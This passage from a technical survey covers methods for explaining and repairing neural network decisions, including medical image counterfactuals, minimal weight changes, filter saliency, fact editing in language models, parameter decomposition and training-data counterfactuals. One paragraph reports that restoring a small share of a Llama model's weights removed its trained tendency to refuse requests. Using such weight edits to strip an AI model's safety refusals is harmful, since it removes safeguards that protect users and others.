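In September 2026, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, objected that all these methods explain one black box with another. Their alternative takes pixel values from real images and uses no generator. It starts with an image that the classifier calls healthy and proceeds as follows:

1. The program finds the most similar image in a reference set that the classifier calls diseased.
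2. It looks up the pixels that were enough to produce that diagnosis. A tool called ReX has already found them by covering parts of the image and checking whether the classification survived.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy image and moves each pixel value inside it one step towards the nearest value from those pixels.
4. It runs the classifier. If the decision hasn't flipped, the program takes a further step, and if no step works, it tries a larger rectangle.
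5. When the decision flips, it smooths the edges of the patch.

An auditor can trace every altered value to a real image and get the same result on every run. She can also choose where to put the rectangle, for example to test whether a change in one part of the brain is enough for the classifier to report a tumour.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. It flipped the classification of 85% of the scans and 67% of the photographs within set limits on visible change. At those limits, it beat both MoPaDi and an adversarial generator called GANterfactual. On the skin photographs, the generators flipped more classifications once larger changes were allowed, though some of their altered images appeared to show a completely different lesion.

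GANterfactual's altered images also resembled one another far more than the originals did. The generator seems to have learned a stock transformation that worked on almost any image, which would be little help to an auditor trying to explain an individual decision. Kelly and colleagues say shortcuts in the classifier itself may have made this worse, so even here it is hard to say which network was responsible. They didn't test the generators from the dermatology audit, which had different safeguards, so their results don't overturn its findings.

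Even without a generator, the method still influences the results. ReX covers pixels with a fixed value, usually black, and a classifier may respond oddly to images with black areas. The choice of reference images limits which changes the program can try. The published tests also run in only one direction, from healthy to diseased.

The larger drawback is that the altered images are less realistic. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't need realism, because the auditor should know if a medically meaningless patch makes a classifier predict cancer. That is a good reason to use the method for finding weaknesses, but a patch of altered pixels may be as hard to interpret as an adversarial example. The method also edits one area at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding an effect like DeepDerm's response to a pink tint over the whole photograph. Kelly and colleagues have not yet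 tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

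## The smallest weight change that flips a decision

A weight counterfactual is a small change to the model's weights that would have flipped the decision for the same applicant, whereas the earlier counterfactuals changed the input. The toy loan model shows that the weights that need to change aren't necessarily the ones responsible for the refusal. Weight counterfactuals appeal to auditors because training stores whatever a model has learned in its weights, so a change that flips the decision might seem to identify the weights responsible.

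The refused applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of 3, and the weights of 2 and −1 give her a score of −1. If the weights change by a and b, her score changes by 1 × a + 3 × b, which must equal 1 to bring her score to the decision boundary at 0. The shortest such change points in the same direction as her inputs (1, 3), because any part of it at right angles to them adds length without affecting her score. The change is therefore k × (1, 3) for some number k, and since k × (1 + 9) = 1, k is 0.1. The smallest weight change is (+0.1, +0.3), with a length of 1/√10, or about 0.316. The new weights of 2.1 and −0.7 give her a score of 2.1 − 2.1 = 0.

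This change is her application multiplied by 0.1. The weight on debt changes three times as much as the weight on income because her debt is three times her income. The old weights affect the change only through her score. A bank that penalised income and rewarded debt, with weights of −4 and 1, would also give her a score of −1, so the smallest change to its weights would again be (+0.1, +0.3).

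As with inputs, the smallest weight change depends on the choice of distance. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes alters only the weight on debt, from −1 to −⅔. Minimizing the largest single change raises both weights by 0.25.

Unlike an input counterfactual, which changes one application and keeps the model fixed, a weight counterfactual changes the model for every applicant. A second applicant, with an income of 1 and a debt of 2.5, scores −0.5 under the old weights and 2.1 − 1.75 = +0.35 under the new ones, so the bank would now approve him too. A third applicant has an income of −1 and a debt of −2.5, both below average. Her score falls from +0.5 to −0.35, so the bank would now reject her.

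### The final layer of a classifier

The same calculation works for the last layer of a large network. Let h be the list of activations, or outputs, from the units in the final hidden layer. The last layer computes each class's score by multiplying these activations by that class's own row of weights and adding up the results. Let the margin m be the winning class's score minus the runner-up's.

To produce a tie, the gap between the two scores has to close by m. Under Euclidean distance, the cheapest way is to lower the winner's score by m/2 and raise the runner-up's by m/2. By the argument from the toy model, the shortest change that moves one score by m/2 points along h and has length m/(2‖h‖), where ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Two rows change by this amount, so the total size is √2 times as large:

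m / (√2 ‖h‖)

Suppose two hidden units have activations of 3 and 1. The winning class has weights of 1 and 2, and the runner-up has weights of 1 and 0, so the scores are 5 and 3. The first unit adds 3 to both scores, so the winner's lead comes entirely from the second unit. The smallest weight change that ties the scores lowers the winner's weights by 0.3 and 0.1 and raises the runner-up's by the same amounts, bringing both scores to 4. Three quarters of this adjustment is to the first unit's weights, even though that unit contributed nothing to the lead.

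An auditor who looked for the weights that changed most would therefore learn which activations were large for this input, not where the network stores a reason for its decision. If a unit's activation were zero, its weights would not change, whatever their values.

### Finding the smallest change by verification

A weight change in an earlier layer passes through later layers before it reaches the scores, and there is no such simple formula for a network of ReLUs. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) calls the general task the minimal modification problem. Given a network, some fixed inputs and a condition on how the network should classify them, the task is to find a network with the same architecture that meets the condition and whose weights are as close as possible to the originals.

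Finding the smallest change across several layers at once is hard because the unknown weight changes multiply one another and pass through ReLUs in between. Goldberger and colleagues therefore allow changes in only one layer. For a fixed input, everything before that layer is constant, so the weight changes are the only unknowns and can be treated as inputs to the rest of the network. Verification software, which can prove whether any input to a network meets a given condition, can then check whether any set of changes, none larger than δ, flips the decision. A binary search finds the smallest such δ to within a small tolerance.

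One of the paper's examples is small enough to solve by hand. For the input (3, 4), two hidden units receive −5 and 2, and the ReLUs turn these into 0 and 2. The score for class 1 is the first unit's output minus the second's, and the score for class 2 is the reverse, so class 2 wins by 2 to −2. Lowering both weights into the second unit by 2/7 (about 0.29) reduces its input by (3 + 4) × 2/7 = 2, which switches it off and makes both scores zero. For class 1 to win, the first unit must also switch on, which requires raising both of its weights by more than 5/7 (about 0.71). The scores stay tied for changes between 2/7 and 5/7. Reaching a tie through the output layer instead would take a change of 1.

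If only the output layer's weights can change, and the size of a change is measured by the largest change to any single weight, the problem becomes a linear program, which is much faster to solve. Goldberger and colleagues used this case for their main test, on a network with 784 inputs, 150 hidden units and 10 outputs that classifies handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. They had trained it to give secret labels to 100 unrelated images, which would help an owner recognise a stolen copy. They looked for the smallest change to the 1,500 output weights that would make the network give some of these images any label other than the secret one.

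| Images relabelled | Distance | Average change | Average accuracy on digits | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | Largest single change | 0.34 | 87% | 86% |
| 1 | Sum of absolute changes | 27.95 | 94% | 56% |
| 5 | Largest single change | 0.79 | 59% | 47% |
| 5 | Sum of absolute changes | 118.09 | 86% | 51% |
| 100 | Largest single change | 2.18 | 5% | 5% |

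The two distances produce very different repairs. For one image the paper shows in detail, minimizing the summed distance changed a single weight by about 35, while minimizing the other changed almost all 1,500 weights by about 0.3 each. The same happens in the toy model, where minimizing the summed distance changes only the weight on the largest input.

Goldberger and colleagues want minimal changes because these should disturb the network's other behavior less. Their results support this only weakly. Relabelling one image with the smallest possible change lowered accuracy by ten percentage points under one distance measure and by up to 41 points under the other. In one run that relabelled five secret images, 80 of the 100 secret images lost their labels.

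In a harder test, the researchers tried to correct the advice of an aircraft collision-avoidance network across a whole range of situations. They repaired one known error, used the verifier to find another, added it to the list of errors to fix and repaired the network again. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still checking the third repair.

### Changing several layers

Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the method to several layers by splitting the network in two. Their program picks new activations for the layer where the halves meet. It then solves a single-layer problem for each half, changing the first so that it produces those activations and the second so that it turns them into the desired class. The program repeats this with other activations until time runs out and keeps the result with the smallest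 combined change.

Changing weights in two layers instead of one can flip a decision with a smaller total change. In the paper's example, a tiny network has scores of 11 and −11. One signal passes through a weight of 0.01 and then a weight of 1,000, which produces an activation of 10. Making the second class win by 0.1 takes a total change of 2.21 if only one layer may change. With two layers, the paper's method sets the weight of 0.01 to zero and raises an output weight from −1 to 1.1, for a total of 2.11.

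An even smaller change, totaling 2.0825, raises the weight of 0.01 to 0.04, which increases the activation to 40, and lowers one output weight from 1 to −1.0525. The scores are then −41.1 and −41. Refaeli and Katz acknowledge that their search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, and this example shows that it can miss it even in a network with a handful of weights.

On a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 units, allowing a second layer to change made little difference. Across 2,000 repairs of a single image, the largest weight change averaged 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with the output layer alone. Accuracy after the repairs averaged 94.0% and 93.9%, respectively. The single-layer search usually finished within a minute, and the two-layer search took longer.

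The researchers also tried one repair across three layers, which produced a change of 0.251. Allowing changes to an extra layer can never increase the true minimum, because the program could leave that layer as it is. The change was therefore probably large because the search was difficult, although one image is too little evidence to be sure.

### A formula for one layer and a bound for many

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, derive an exact formula for changing any one layer. Let z be the activations entering the layer. Choose the scores that the network should produce, and let Δ be the change in the layer's output, before its activation function, that would lead the later layers to produce them. For a single input, the smallest weight change is

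Δ zᵀ / ‖z‖²

and its size is ‖Δ‖/‖z‖. The notation Δ zᵀ means that every unit's weights change by a multiple of z, and Δ sets the multiple for each unit. In the toy model, Δ is 1 and z is (1, 3), which gives (0.1, 0.3) again. In the final layer of a classifier, Δ is −m/2 for the winner and +m/2 for the runner-up.

In earlier layers, as in the final layer, the weights into any one unit that change most are those attached to the largest incoming activations. Differences between units are more informative, because Δ depends on how the later layers use each unit's output.

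The formula works only if one can calculate backwards from the desired scores to the layer's output, at least for small changes. ReLUs can prevent this because they turn every negative value into zero. The formula gives the smallest weight change only for one chosen set of scores. Evans and Tanner chose to move the top two scores until they just crossed, which requires the smallest weight change in the final layer. In an earlier layer, another set of scores might flip the decision with a smaller change.

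They tested the formula on a five-layer network with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero. For each layer, they trained only that layer's weights to flip one decision, with a penalty on the size of the weight change.

| Layer changed | Smallest change by the formula | Smallest trained change that flipped the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 |
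| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 |

Training found no weight change that flipped the decision and was smaller than the formula's, though changes to the last two layers came close to it in size. With a heavier penalty, training produced smaller changes that didn't flip the decision. The test used one input and three penalty settings, so it doesn't rule out a smaller change to the early layers that would flip the decision.

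When several layers change together, Evans and Tanner have no formula, but they prove a lower bound. Let L be the most that the network's scores can move, measured by Euclidean length, per unit of weight change. Any change that flips the decision must then have a size of at least

m / (√2 L)

The bound holds because a flip requires the top two scores to move towards each other by m in total. The smallest such move shifts each score by m/2, a Euclidean distance of m/√2. Since one unit of weight change moves the scores by at most L, the weights must change by at least m/(√2 L). If only the final layer changes, L equals ‖h‖ and the bound equals the smallest change derived earlier.

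The bound holds for networks of any architecture and depth, but it is usually too conservative because L describes the worst possible direction of change. L is also hard to compute for a large network. Evans and Tanner estimate it from how the scores respond near the current weights, so their result is not a proven limit.

### Why weight distance has no natural unit

Hamman and colleagues objected to measuring model changes by the weights, because a ReLU unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the model's output. The same objection applies to weight counterfactuals. A unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 turns a positive input x into 2x × 3 = 6x. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives 20x × 0.3, which is also 6x. Suppose someone wants to lower the output at x = 1 from 6 to 5 by changing a single weight.

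| Version | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Change needed in the incoming weight | Change needed in the outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled | 20 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.05 |

Rescaling switches which weight needs the smaller change, from the incoming weight to the outgoing one. Increasing the factor beyond 10 would make the required change to the outgoing weight arbitrarily small. The size of a weight counterfactual therefore depends partly on how the network is parameterized.

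This undermines comparisons between layers. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists leaky ReLUs among the functions that allow such rescaling, so Evans and Tanner's five-layer network could be rewritten to make a different layer look the most sensitive. Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Refaeli and Katz's network doesn't necessarily make more fragile decisions than Goldberger and colleagues' digit network, even though the largest weight change needed to relabel an image was about 0.03 in the first and 0.34 in the second.

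*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes another symmetry. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, but the two versions may be far apart when compared weight by weight.

In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) propose a distance that rescaling does not change. It compares the products of the weights along each path from input to output. The path through the example unit has a product of 2 × 3 = 6 in one version and 20 × 0.3 = 6 in the other, so the distance between the versions is zero. Lowering the output at x = 1 from 6 to 5 requires changing the product by 1 in both versions.

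They also prove that if no weight changes sign, the output can change by at most this distance times the largest input value (or times 1, if every input is less than 1). Their proof doesn't cover attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different words.

### Repair, margins and compression

Weight counterfactuals explain little about a decision, but they are useful for repairing networks. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired BERT and DistilBERT, two language models that classify text. The method searches for a small change to the second-to-last layer that gives every sentence on a repair list the correct label and keeps the label of every text on a protected list unchanged, both by a set margin. It approximates the effect of the change as linear, solves for the best change, updates the network and repeats until the repairs hold in the real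 network.

In one test, the repair list held 108 sentences that attackers had altered to make DistilBERT misjudge whether they were positive or negative. The program corrected the model's judgment of all 108. The table shows how the repair affected the model's classification of 2,000 other reviews, all of which it had classified correctly before, and of a new set of altered sentences.

| Protected reviews | Accuracy on other reviews | Accuracy on new altered sentences |
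|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

With only two possible labels, an accuracy of 0.8% means that the repaired model reversed nearly every answer. The model had misjudged every sentence on the repair list, so reversing its answers would correct them all. Nothing in the calculation protected its other answers, just as nothing protected the loan model's third applicant, who lost her loan. Even with 800 protected reviews, the repair spoiled about one in twelve of the others.

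Language models can now make some of these repairs. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and had it modify them without training. It completed all 59 repairs whose correct answer followed from the weights alone, but only 25 of the 79 that also depended on how the network handled real data that Astra couldn't see. It failed all four attempts to make a cat-or-dog classifier label pugs as cats while leaving other predictions unchanged.

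In the group of repairs with the most failures, Astra had to undo the effects of training on wrongly labelled photographs. It chose the size of each repair by judgment, without running the repaired network, and 31 of 43 attempts failed. On 30 tests chosen from those where Astra had done worst, its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29, compared with Astra's 13.

Weight counterfactuals also measure how narrowly a model reached a decision. Within one layer of one network, the scale of the weights is the same for every input, so the sizes of the changes can be compared. Inputs with the same score can need different weight changes. In the toy model, an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 9 scores −1, like the first applicant, but a weight change of 1/√97, about 0.10, would flip her decision. Her inputs are larger, so the same shift in the weights moves her score further. An auditor could use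 this measure to find refusals that depend on the exact values of the weights and send them for human review.

The third use is to check whether compressing a network will change a decision. Companies often round a network's weights or simplify its weight matrices to make it cheaper to run. In the toy model, rounding cannot overturn the first applicant's refusal if it moves each weight by less than 0.25. The lack of a natural unit matters less here, because rounding acts on the numbers as stored. Rounding to whole numbers would leave the ReLU unit with weights of 2 and 3 unchanged, but it would turn the rescaled unit's 0.3 into 0 and eliminate its output.

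Evans and Tanner applied their theory to Phi-2, a language model whose weight matrices have a rank of up to 2,560. Rank is the number of independent patterns in a matrix, and reducing it can save storage. Using gradients in place of the exact formula, they estimated that the rank could fall to about 1,900 without changing the outputs on the samples they considered. Under the more cautious bound, it could fall only to about 2,100. They describe the gradient-based figure as a sensitivity analysis, not a formal guarantee, so a company would still need to test the compressed model on its own cases.

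## Misclassified photographs: which weights an error is sensitive to

Finding the smallest weight change that flips a decision usually takes a search. Computing the gradient takes less computation, because one backward pass through a network gives the sensitivity of an error to every weight. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) used the gradient to look for the weights responsible for misclassified photographs. Their main model was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and most of the photographs came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories.

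### Building a sensitivity profile

The method starts from the loss, the number that training reduces. The loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, so anyone computing it has to know the correct answer. The sensitivity of the error to a weight θᵢ is the size of the loss's derivative, without its sign:

|∂L/∂θᵢ|

Suppose the refused applicant in the toy loan model would have repaid, so the refusal was an error. With the standard loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), and her score of −1, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights are −0.73 × (1, 3). The sensitivity is 0.73 for the weight on income and 2.19 for the weight on debt. This sensitivity profile and the smallest weight change are both her application multiplied by a constant.

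ResNet-50 has millions of weights, so Levin and colleagues average the sensitivities within each filter, which gives roughly 25,000 numbers. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, often to detect one kind of edge, shape or texture. The photographs have to come from outside the training data, because training has already pushed the gradients on that data close to zero.

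The raw list looks much the same for most photographs, with the highest values in the early layers. Early filters detect edges and textures that occur almost everywhere. There are also fewer of them, so each has more influence, and their effects build up on the way through the network. To find out what is unusual about one photograph, Levin and colleagues subtract each filter's average over the whole validation set and divide by its standard deviation:

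(s − μ) / σ

Suppose an early filter has a sensitivity of 52 on a misclassified photograph, against an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A late filter has a sensitivity of 4, against an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The early filter's raw sensitivity is much higher, but its standardised value is only 0.4, while the late filter's is 4.

Misclassified photographs had higher standardised values on average than correctly classified ones, especially in the deeper layers. Levin and colleagues took this as a sign that the salient filters, those with the highest values, are the ones that malfunction. But the loss alone would produce much of the difference, because an error raises the whole profile whether or not any particular weight is at fault. If the toy model had been right to refuse the applicant, her sensitivities would have been 0.27 and 0.81 instead of 0.73 and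 2.19, with the same weights and application.

### Switching filters off and adjusting them

A more direct test is to switch the salient filters off and see whether the error goes away. Levin and colleagues did this for every ImageNet validation photograph that ResNet-50 got wrong. Switching off the 100 most salient filters lowered the model's confidence in the wrong answer by up to 30%. Switching off 100 random filters lowered it by about 7%, and switching off the 100 least salient had no effect. Confidence in the right answer rose most when about 20 salient filters were off. The share of corrected photographs peaked at 12% with about 30 filters off, then fell as more were switched off.

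The profile finds filters that matter to the prediction, but 88% of the errors remained even at the best setting. The same researchers also switched off salient filters for photographs that the model classified correctly, and its confidence fell too. Filters with high values seem to support whatever answer the model gives, right or wrong.

In another test, they adjusted the filters instead of removing them. For each misclassified photograph, they made a single training step that changed only a few filters. Adjusting the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these photographs as adjusting the entire network. This is somewhat expected, since a step of a given size lowers the loss most where the gradient is largest.

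The effect on other photographs is more informative. For each photograph, the researchers searched a separately collected test set for the ten misclassified images with the most similar profiles, and checked whether the adjustment also corrected those. Adjusting salient filters corrected more of them than adjusting random or least salient filters. However, the count covered only photographs the model already got wrong, so it leaves out any new errors the adjustment caused. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that some occurred.

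### Do photographs with similar profiles look alike?

Photographs with similar sensitivity profiles often don't look alike pixel by pixel, but they tend to involve the same mistake. The nearest neighbours of a Great Pyrenees that the model took for a Kuvasz, another large white dog, were mostly photographs with the same confusion or its reverse. One group consisted of beagles and basset hounds photographed from above or with their legs out of view, which hid a main difference between the breeds, leg length. In another network, VGG-19, comparing profiles only in the early layers gave neighbours that shared colours, while comparing them in the deeper layers gave neighbours that shared more abstract features.

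Among the ten nearest neighbours of a misclassified photograph, only 10.8% on average were correctly classified, compared with 89.0% for a correctly classified photograph.

The measure itself produces part of this grouping. When a model mistakes a beagle for a basset hound, the gradient mostly reflects the difference between those two classes. The opposite mistake reverses the signs, but the profile ignores signs. Two photographs can therefore have similar profiles because they share the same pair of labels, even if the model misclassified them for different reasons. The missing legs are better evidence of a shared cause, but they are the researchers' interpretation of a few examples.

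### From filters back to the image

A list of filter numbers is hard to interpret, so Levin and colleagues trace the filters back to the image's pixels. They take the ten most salient filters, multiply their values in the profile by 100 and measure the distance between the original and exaggerated profiles. The gradient of that distance with respect to each pixel shows which parts of the image affect the ten filters most.

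The researchers' main example is a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 classified as a killer whale. The map highlighted a seal and a boat. Covering the seal did not correct the answer, which suggests that the model had not simply mistaken the seal for a killer whale. Covering all the most highlighted areas did correct it, whereas covering other parts made the model more confident in the wrong answer. The researchers then pasted the seal and the boat onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. ImageNet's killer whales often appear near man-made structures, so the model may have learned to associate the combination with the label.

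This is good evidence about the photograph, whichever method suggested where to look. The ten filters' values fell by 80% as the researchers covered the highlighted areas, which links the filters to those areas but doesn't show that the filters caused the mistake.

### Is a sensitive weight a responsible one?

*Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory* (2023), which builds on the method, describes the importance of weights with large gradients as a hypothesis, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

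The gradient describes the effects of only very small weight changes. On 100 photographs, Levin and colleagues compared their profiles with a search for the small weight change that most affected the loss. For tiny changes, the two methods agreed on 95 of the 100 most salient filters, but the agreement weakened as the changes grew, and switching a filter off is a large change. A ReLU unit that is off has a gradient of zero, so it never appears in the profile, even if the error occurred because the unit should have been on.

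The scale of the weights also matters, because rescaling them can change a network's gradients without changing its outputs. Standardisation cancels this effect for the rescaled filter, whose average and standard deviation change by the same factor. The effect doesn't fully cancel for filters in the next layer, because only some of their weights change.

The hardest problem is that weights can substitute for one another. Suppose a network mistakes a shark for a killer whale because two filters each add 3 to the score for "killer whale", giving it 6, while "shark" scores 4. Switching off either filter corrects the error, so a successful correction at one doesn't show that the other played no part. If each filter added 5 instead, "killer whale" would still lead by 5 to 4 with either one switched off, and testing the filters one at a time would miss both.

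Engineers who repair networks try to narrow the choice of weights with extra conditions. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes a method that selects weights with both a large gradient and a large effect on the output. NeuRecoverLite, the tool in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), keeps weights that affect the output for misclassified inputs but not for correctly classified ones. This has a similar purpose to standardisation. These conditions produce better candidates for repair, but they don't show which weights caused the error.

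### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Language models provide a large test of the idea that one should repair a model where the information is. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with Causal Tracing, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
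2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the probability comes back.

If the probability recovers, those layers carried the fact. The researchers then used the ROME editing method to write a false fact into one layer at a time, and compared how well each edit worked with the tracing results. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

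ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain in that test. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average across these, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so, which lets an edit in one layer override information from another. They conclude that where a fact is and where to change it are separate questions, not that tracing is wrong.

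Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, took the criticism further. Earlier research had selected 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads, which move information between words, as the place where the model represents truthfulness. With the original, simple edit, editing those 16 heads worked clearly better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective to edit as fine-tuning the whole model.

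This also weakens the filter tests. Levin and colleagues compared salient filters with random ones, but they switched the random filters off or gave them one training step rather than searching for the best change to them.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) partly defend localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they confirmed that choosing components by their effect on the output was often no better than updating the whole model. But when they edited the layers where the model's internal representation of an athlete comes to include the athlete's sport, the old answer was less likely to return when they asked a multiple-choice question or retrained the model on some of the original facts. An edit that changes one answer shows that the edited weights can control it. There is much better evidence that the edit reached the stored information if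 the old answer also does not return under other questions.

### Finding the weights behind a behaviour

Newer methods search for sets of weights that work together instead of scoring each weight by its gradient. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model, from before and after a stage of training. The method learns a ranking of the weight changes between them. At each step it picks a random number k, undoes roughly the top k changes, keeps the others and adjusts the ranking according to how the model then behaves. The sets are nested like Russian dolls, so one ranking covers every size.

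Restoring 2% of the weights in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 1% in an 8-billion-parameter one, to their earlier values removed a trained tendency to refuse requests and largely preserved general abilities. Restoring the same number of weights selected by a gradient-based method damaged those abilities more. An auditor can interpret such a result more easily than the smallest weight change that would remove the tendency, because the model once had the restored values. Restoring those weights was enough to remove the tendency, but restoring a different set of the same size might also have been enough.

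### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition starts from the observation that single weights may be the wrong unit. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction v and adds that amount of u to the output. Training optimizes the parts so that only a few are necessary for any one input.

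*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) demonstrated a version of this on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied it to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two parts in the first layer made the model much less likely to predict the right sport but had little effect on unrelated examples. The model still named Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit removed the link in only one direction.

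In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed an entire small language model, with 67 million parameters in four layers. About 10,000 parts were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each word or word fragment. Their method, VPD, accounts for weights that can stand in for one another. It counts a part as unnecessary only if the output is preserved when that part and the other unnecessary ones are removed in any combination, wholly or partly. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as necessary. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the program searches for the ones that change the output most.

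After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six parts active, the probability is 0.895. These parts suggest a simple explanation, since some carry the information that a princess is female and others respond to the verb. But when the program partly restored the other parts in the most damaging way, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a set of 150 parts, the same test gave a probability of 0.443. The six parts were enough to produce "her", but an auditor who examined only those would have missed most of the calculation.

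Even the larger set is incomplete, and the full decomposition fails if the search for damaging combinations runs long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote one part by hand to make the model turn its emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

Larger models are harder to analyze. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) used a method called ASPD to decompose one matrix in each of three models into parts, each tied to a feature of the model's activations. To measure how interpretable the parts were, they gave a language model four texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and had it pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

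| Model | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Removing ASPD's parts also had more focused effects than removing random parts, while removing VPD's parts did not. However, Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirement about removing parts in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. ASPD's parts are easier to interpret, but there is less assurance that other parts couldn't perform the same function.

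### Errors with a known location

None of these studies of trained models could check its answer against a known cause. Researchers can create a known cause by damaging a network themselves. In *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026), AI agents diagnosed and repaired all 15 models with planted faults of kinds they had not seen before, such as a reversed order of input channels. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters correctly named the corrupted matrix in a damaged copy of itself, because the matrix's largest weights were far larger than the typical ones.

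Such faults leave numerical traces that ordinary errors may not. The agents in *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) relied on clues such as stray digits in the damaged weights, which they could use without knowing what the weights compute. When the experimenters removed the stray digits, the agents could not repair either of the two models without help.

Mistakes that a network learns are harder to locate. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani trained photograph classifiers on wrong breed names for different lengths of time. GPT-6 Astra repaired five of ten networks that had trained this way for half a round, but only one of ten that had trained for eight rounds. Early on, most of the damage was a uniform shift in each row of weights, which a single correction could remove. With more training, the damage spread into the hidden units.

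## Text classifiers and reward models: which training examples a decision depends on

When a network has learned a mistake, the cause may be easier to find in its training examples than in its weights. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) studied counterfactuals about the training data. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, they looked for the smallest set of examples whose removal before training would have flipped a given prediction.

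One of Yang and colleagues' classifiers judged a film review to be negative, although it praised the film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". Leaving out a single training example would have reversed the prediction. That example was a negative review, "An overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", which shares a few words with the first review but expresses the opposite opinion. The researchers hope people could use such findings to contest decisions. For instance, a student given a poor grade by an automated marker could argue that the training essay on which the grade depended had nothing to do with theirs.

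### Two search algorithms

Retraining the classifier without every possible set is out of the question, since 6,920 film reviews already contain about 24 million pairs. The simpler of the two algorithms estimates the effects instead:

1. For each training example, estimate how much the predicted probability would change if the classifier trained without it.
2. Sort the examples, starting with those whose removal would push the probability furthest towards the other class.
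3. Add up the estimated changes in that order until the total crosses the decision threshold, usually 0.5. The examples counted so far are the proposed set.
4. If the total never crosses the threshold, report failure.

Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.56 and the largest estimated drops are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The third drop brings the probability to 0.49, so the algorithm proposes those three examples.

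The second algorithm tries to shrink this set. It moves the model's weights to roughly where they would be without the set, estimates the effects again from there, and looks for a smaller subset that would be enough. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 rounds on average.

The classifiers were logistic regressions, which work like the single unit in the toy loan model but with many more inputs. The inputs were either word counts or the numbers that the language model BERT produces for a text. The table shows the second algorithm's results, with word counts first and BERT second. The last two columns show shares of all test cases.

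| Task | Training examples | Average set size | Set found | Flip confirmed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
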